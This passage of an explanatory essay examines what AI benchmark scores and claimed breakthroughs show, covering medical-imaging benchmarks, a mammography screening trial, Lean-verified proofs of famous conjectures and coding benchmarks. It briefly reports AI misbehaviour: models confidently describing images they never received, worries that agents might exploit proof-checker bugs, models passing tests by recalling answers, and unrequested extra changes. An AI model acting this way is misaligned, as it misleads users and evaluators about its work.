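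The small model had been trained on half a million sample questions and had picked up patterns in how the questions and answer options were written. The radiologists had no such practice, so the result doesn't mean that the model was better at radiology. If a program can reach a score without the X-ray, the same score is poor evidence that another program can read X-rays, so the benchmark has weak construct validity.

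Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six other benchmarks and tested four leading models from 2025. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. In a separate test with no images, leading models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro about medical images that did not exist, its diagnoses often included urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report about an image the model never received.

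To get a fairer test, the team discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which removed about three quarters of them. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a microscopy benchmark then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The lower figure probably understates how well the model reads images, because the filter also removes questions that were guessed correctly by luck, leaving too many whose wording points to a wrong answer.

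*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a follow-up on chest X-rays, had more mixed results. A text-only model answered 55.3% of 2,548 questions correctly. Two image-reading models did worse, but three did better, and the best reached 68.8%. On questions about whether a particular finding was present, a program that used only the image scored 72.2% and the text-only model scored 57.5%, while always answering "no" would have scored 52%. The X-rays clearly contain useful information, and some models use it, but a model's total score does not show how much it relies on the image.

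### When the disease is rare

Even a program that reads images well can produce mostly false alarms. If p is the share of people tested who have the disease, then the share of positive results that are correct is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Take a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on 10,000 people.

| Share with the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Positive results that are correct |
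|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 0.7% | 63 | 993 | 6% |

The program is equally good in both rows. In the second, only 70 people have the disease, so the false alarms among the other 9,930 far outnumber the cases it correctly detects. Test collections often contain similar numbers of sick and healthy people, as most of those in the Covid-19 papers did. Screening is closer to the second row. In the Swedish trial described below, about 0.7% of the women had a breast cancer that doctors found at the screening or before the next one was due.

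Zech's team set the threshold so that the program trained at Mount Sinai would catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its positive results were correct, but at the NIH only 1.4% were. Nearly all of this difference arose because pneumonia was rarer at the NIH. The program's specificity was also lower there, but even with its Mount Sinai specificity, only about 2% of its positive results at the NIH would have been correct.

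### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, unlike these studies, followed patients whose care depended on a computer program, in the Swedish national breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial worked and what the screening found.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for higher-risk examinations, could turn on marks around suspicious spots after finishing their own reading. They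 made every final decision. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The table also includes later results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening is planned.

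| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In the earlier DREAM challenge, adding programs to the joint decisions of two Swedish radiologists did not improve the results. The screening software was newer than the DREAM programs, and radiologists could respond to it.

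The radiologists were still essential. About 3,800 examinations received a score of 10, and recalling all of those women would have more than tripled the number of recalls. For roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39%.

### Why interval cancers matter more

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and a woman treated for one goes through surgery or radiation without benefit. A program that found many such cancers would still have a high detection rate. Interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next, tend to be aggressive. If screening finds dangerous tumours earlier, the number of interval cancers should fall.

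The trial mainly tested whether AI would raise the interval cancer rate. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed by a small margin. Lund University announced the result in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have 11 fewer interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be chance. It also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), which is encouraging but no more certain.

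Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the groups were alike, the control group probably had several dozen similar cancers that were still undiscovered at the end of the follow-up. Some of these will show up at a later screening, and finding such cancers earlier may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and these two results don't show how many of each kind there were.

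The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle this, because every harmless cancer that screening finds also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which was 338/420, or 80%, with AI. If the AI group had had the same total as the control group, 355, and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%, and slightly less than half of the improvement over the control group would have remained.

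The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening with AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. It found no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless, than were found in the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. Early detection probably accounts for much of the increase, but the trial can't show how much. The next screening round would help settle this, because the control group should catch up if the extra cancers were early finds.

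The trial has also not shown whether fewer women will die of breast cancer. It tested one program with one make of X-ray machine, in a country where doctors recall only about 2% of women. In the United States they recall 9% to 10%, according to Schaffter and colleagues, and usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. American clinics would then have no second reading to eliminate, so any benefit would have to come from the program's risk scores and marks. MASAI cannot show how much those contributed, because it tested them together with the change in how readings were assigned.

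### Adoption in 2026

Regulators had approved AI products for radiology long before this evidence existed. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. To get clearance in the US, a maker usually has to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial like MASAI.

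AI is now moving into routine use in breast screening. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have started using it. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several Swedish and Danish programmes had already adopted it, largely because they were short of staff, and that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

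The shortage of radiologists in many countries also helps explain why demand for them has not collapsed. In MASAI, the program replaced the second reader for most women, which saved 48,444 readings, almost ten years of work for someone who reads 5,000 a year. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the women recalled still needed further examinations. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a health care news outlet, Gommers said the time saved could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten patients' waiting times.

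## Mathematics, where a proof can be checked

Even a trial as large as the Swedish one is evidence about only one program, in clinics like those that took part. A mathematical proof covers every case its theorem describes, including cases nobody has examined. If the theorem settles the question mathematicians were asking, a correct proof supports the last of the four claims that "solved" can express, that the question has been answered. In 2026, AI systems found such proofs for several famous problems. Contest scores and benchmarks of open problems are weaker evidence of what these systems can do.

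### Contest scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced scores of 100%, according to the news agency AFP.

The Olympiad is close to a blind test, because its problems are new and stay secret until the competition. But the people who set the problems already know the solutions, and they choose ones that a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours. Full marks are therefore good evidence of skill at short, hard problems, but they don't settle any open question. The test also can't measure improvement beyond the maximum score of 42 points. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*,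 the mathematician Daniel Litt treated Olympiad gold as a baseline for what to expect of leading models.

### Open problems graded by models

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 open problems for *OpenProblemBench*, 46 from mathematics and 36 from physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Seven AI systems had up to 12 hours for each problem and no internet access. The problems have no reference answers, so four language models independently graded every solution.

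OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0% of the problems solved, but the four graders disagreed about its solutions. Two accepted nine each, another accepted 13, and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, accepted 15. Across all seven systems, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 30 solutions, 22 of them from the two OpenAI models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max accepted 36, only 14 of them from OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour arguments written in its own style, or it may be better at finding errors in the other systems' proofs. Without reference answers, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

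Agreement among the graders is more persuasive. One problem is to determine whether the error in an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling vanishes as the points of a network gain more neighbours, however large the network is. Other systems made only partial progress, but Astra found an upper limit on the error that does not depend on the network's size, and all four graders accepted its proof. The graders are language models, however, and all four could have overlooked the same gap.

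Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* avoids this weakness in its collection of open problems by including only problems whose answers a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one is very hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments. Most theorems have no such object to test, so a person or a program has to check the argument itself.

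### What Lean verifies

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A Lean proof spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

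Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

When the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to check the argument by hand, but people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who helped to popularise Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem looks like this:

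for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, though, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. That mistake does little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone meant to write Goldbach's conjecture but typed "every even prime above 2" instead of "every even number above 2". There are no such primes, so the statement has no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

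Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean version of the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He also reports that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers contains a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never said that it covered more.

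An author can also add an extra axiom, or fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", and the file will still compile. To catch this, a reader can have Lean list everything the theorem depends on. An ordinary theorem needs at most three standard axioms.

The kernel may have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do so unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

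### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers s except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) is zero only where s has real part 1/2. If true, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

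On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the Lean language and its library Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

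They could rule out a mistaken statement because Mathlib already contained one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it, more than a year before the proof, so nobody can have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument. In ordinary notation it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 is a technicality. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ an artificial value at 1, and the condition excludes that point. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement exactly.

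Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written by a different programmer, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems. The theorems also include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. On 25 November another Anthropic team posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

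Rubinstein and Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The verdicts come from the kernels, which are ordinary programs, so the company's AI was not grading its own work. Dozens of other people also compiled the same files and got the same result.

### Why a proof needs no sample

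Before the proof, computers had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros lie on Riemann's line. That many successes without a failure would settle a question in medicine or weather forecasting, but not in mathematics. For example, the logarithmic integral, a simple formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, is slightly too high for every number anyone has tried. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first such case may be a number with more than 300 digits.

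A checked proof covers all the zeros, so it doesn't depend on a sample being representative. It also needs no threshold, because an argument that is 99% complete has not proved the theorem. Proof checking avoids the ceiling that errors in laboratory structures set for CASP, because the kernel compares each step with exact rules rather than a measurement.

The proof does not give people an explanation they can follow. Rubinstein has been writing one with help from three AI systems, and his draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements. It does not fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated guide that maps the argument in 14 parts to help people read it.

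This gap is narrower than the one AlphaFold left about how proteins fold, because Riemann's question, whether the zeros lie on the line, now has an answer. But mathematicians also hoped to apply the proof's ideas to other problems, and they can't do that until they understand it.

### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

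OpenAI published a proof on 24 November 2026 that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4, whatever number system the entries come from. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the proof's two halves. A method from early October achieves an exponent of 9/4, and several mathematicians have since proved this again in their own ways. The November paper shows that no method can achieve a lower exponent. It also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

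The Lean version is slightly narrower than the paper, since it covers methods that add, subtract and multiply but do not divide. This makes little difference to the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed without changing it, at least in infinite number systems. Only the paper supports the limit for each particular size. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported that two kernels had accepted an important part of the Lean code.

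None of this makes the method fast in practice. An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, and it leaves out the constant in front. Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 multiplications. It beats the schoolbook method when

C × n^2.25 < n³, or n > C^(4/3)

Two invented values of C show how much it matters. If C is 1,000, the new method beats the schoolbook method once the matrices have more than 10,000 rows, and Strassen's method once they have more than about 240,000. If C is a million, it needs more than 100 million rows to beat the schoolbook method, and one matrix of that size would fill about 80 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) writes the method out explicitly, which should make it easier to estimate the real C.

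Maier expects no change to practical computing, and there is no sign so far that the method is faster at any matrix size used in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results that OpenAI released in October, but he expected practical uses to follow once people understood the ideas. The theorem therefore answers a question that researchers had worked on for more than 50 years, but it has not changed the programs that multiply matrices. By contrast, forecasters gained a better tool for predicting hurricane tracks but no new theory of storms.

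### Solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

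The problems had already been solved before 2025, and GPT-5 found the papers containing the solutions. The search was still useful, because a forgotten solution does little to help people working on the problem. It was evidence that the model could find and recognise relevant papers, which is a different ability from proving something new.

Lean's kernel accepts a correct proof whether it is original or copied from a 1960s journal. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is of a result that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. To show that a result is new, somebody has to search the literature. Li and colleagues did so for their 82 problems and found no complete solutions, but a search can miss an obscure paper, as Bloom's list shows. Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't rule out copying either, because the paper may have been in its training data. There is much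 less doubt about famous problems, because mathematicians would have noticed a published proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much of mathematics?

In December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. AI helped bring the count for the previous six months to 32, more than the total for 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

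An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate that about half of notable conjectures are proved within 100 years. At that rate, one conjecture on a list of 100 would be proved roughly every year and a half. AI Impacts warns of biases in its sample, but they would have to be very large to explain the difference.

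The AI systems also did more than disprove conjectures. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The one-third success rate applies to famous problems, not to mathematics as a whole. It may be unusually high because AI companies put the most effort into famous problems, though these problems are also famous partly because they went unsolved for so long. The rate is lower on a broader list. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model for the October release and published results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. The model used only about three hours of ordinary computing per problem on average, so 6% is not a limit on what it could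 solve.

The website Left to Solve has a longer list of 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 of them are stated in Lean. Any list of problems leaves out work that does not start from a stated problem, such as choosing good definitions, building a theory or noticing which question to ask.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians may run short of good problems. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few of them teach mathematicians anything. If Tao is right, a count like djbinder's could fall sharply in a year or two because few good problems are left on the list, even as the systems keep improving.

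## Software engineering, from passing tests to finished products

Programmers also check their work by machine, but their usual method, the software test, proves much less than Lean does. A test runs a program on an example and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only the cases its author thought of. Most AI coding benchmarks rely on tests. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of what AI models can do, and the top score reached 96% in July 2026. By then AI was writing most of the code at some companies, but the number of finished products had grown far less than the amount of code.

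### How SWE-bench Verified works

Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, which also records past changes. Users report bugs as "issues". Someone with a fix submits it as a pull request (a proposed change), and the maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge it into the official code.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues that programmers had already resolved, from 12 projects written in the language Python. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the procedure:

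1. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix.
2. It explores the code, runs commands and edits files.
3. The evaluator runs two sets of hidden tests on the edited code. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other set passed before and should still pass, which guards against new damage.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

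In one task, the website software Django queried its database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The original fix was two lines of code that stop the query if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified because many tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, were unfair. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each one, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company also wanted to track how far models can act on their own, which it treats as a safety risk.

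The best models solved 40% to 52% of the tasks in early 2025, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The top score was 80.9% by February 2026. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives 96.0% in July.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

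OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

Most of these tasks had tests that were too narrow because they required a detail that the issue never mentions. One issue is a request for better diagrams of a program's structure, but its tests require a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests were too wide. One original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

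The models had also been trained on some of the answers, because the repositories are public and AI companies use them as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

The audit makes the latest scores hard to interpret. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. Opus 5 failed only about 20 tasks per run, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes, or worked out from the surrounding code what the tests would require. The reviewers may also have underestimated what a good programmer could guess. OpenAI has some evidence that its own model relied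 on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled which version of Django had introduced a setting that the tests required. A rise from 84% to 96% is therefore weak evidence of greater skill.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject correct work, while others let incomplete fixes pass, so the net effect on scores is unclear.

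Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Benchmark owners would publish their audits, their checks for leaks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The rule would have helped here, since OpenAI's audit came 18 months after the benchmark's release.

### Would maintainers accept the changes?

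Even a fair test can't show whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions. METR therefore asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes as they would any real submission. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 issues. All but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

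They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although all of them had originally been merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The benchmark scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share of tasks with an acceptable solution.

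Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's style. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, despite passing the tests. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

A reader can make a rough correction to any headline score by multiplying:

share of acceptable solutions = pass rate × acceptance rate among solutions that pass

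| Pass rate | If maintainers accept 50% | If maintainers accept 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 80.9% (best in February 2026) | 40% | 61% |
| 96.0% (Opus 5, July 2026) | 48% | 72% |

If only half of the solutions that pass the tests are acceptable, a model that improved its test score from 96% to 100% would raise its share of acceptable work by only two percentage points, from 48% to 50%. Raising the acceptance rate to 75% while the test score stayed at 96% would add 24 points, but the benchmark score would not change.

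The multiplication assumes that maintainers would refuse everything that fails the tests. The 31 failing changes in METR's sample covered 27 issues, and the tests wrongly rejected a good solution for only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but it looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail. A model can also write a bad solution to a task with an unfair test. A bigger uncertainty is the 50% rate, which has probably risen with newer models, because the main improvement between the last two Claude models METR tested was in code quality.

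METR doesn't regard the maintainers' refusals as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments.

### Harder benchmarks

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure more of what maintainers care about. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model, one for working solutions and one that also requires good design. GPT-5.5 drops from 56.8% on the first to 15.9% on the second, and Claude Fable 5 from 46.5% to 29.1%. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 only when design counts, so a buyer who wants well-designed code might choose the wrong model by looking only at the first score.

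The tasks have also become larger. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks written by practising engineers, with a typical solution of 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, including partial credit. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, just as CASP chose targets in 2026 that were difficult for AlphaFold3. These scores therefore probably understate how well the models would do on an ordinary engineer's tasks.

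Another benchmark, SWE-CoWork, places a model in a simulated company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Part of this gap is arithmetic. If an assignment had six independent tests and a model had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only 6% of the time. The completion rate is relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is a weaker guide to how much work the agent would save a person who finishes the job.

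### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability when narrow tests fail correct work, or when the model has poor tools or tight limits. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the tools in its version of SWE-bench Verified and changed the limits on how much text a model could process. The models it retested scored significantly higher.

In ProgramBench, another coding benchmark Anthropic discusses, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Opus 5 passed 83% of the tests after one session and 93% after five, so a one-session limit would have understated its ability. Anthropic also left out 34 of the 200 tasks because their original programs failed more than 10% of the tests.

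On FrontierCode, which grades code quality as well as function, Opus 5 did worse at its highest effort settings because it made improvements nobody had asked for, which the grader penalised. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored its performance on most of the affected tasks. The higher score is closer to what the model can do, but the lower one is fairer for judging what users get if they don't know to add that instruction.

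A model's score can partly reflect another model's work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark called FrontierBench, safety filters redirected requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 during 26% of the attempts. Fable 5's score of 33.7% therefore combines the results of both models. Errors of this kind matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a score that is too low can make a model look safe.

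### Trials with experienced developers

A benchmark score does not show how much time AI saves a programmer. METR measured this between February and June 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

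This surprised METR, partly because models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. One reason for the result, suggested by the maintainer study, may be that developers spent time repairing code that worked but was not good enough to merge.

The first trial's result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates.

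Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some declined to take part in the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but about two with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts her work from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%.

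METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but might make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records instead of a trial to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

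Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He's team compared each developer before and after starting to use it, relative to colleagues in the same months. This gave a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or something else at the company may have caused it, so the effect of AI lies between 1.5 and 2.09. The company had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the team considers its results an upper bound for the industry.

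The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, which suggests that obvious mistakes did not become more common. But programmers revert only what they notice and choose to undo, and the data don't cover service failures, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain.

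### From code to releases

He et al. counted pull requests, which are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work past that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

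| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since both find that the number of pull requests roughly doubled or more. A company that stopped counting at pull requests would miss most of the shrinkage. The developers in this study were not randomly assigned to use AI either, although before they adopted it, their activity had followed the same trend as that of the developers they were matched with.

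Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. A growing share of the new apps have almost no users.

### Why the gains shrink

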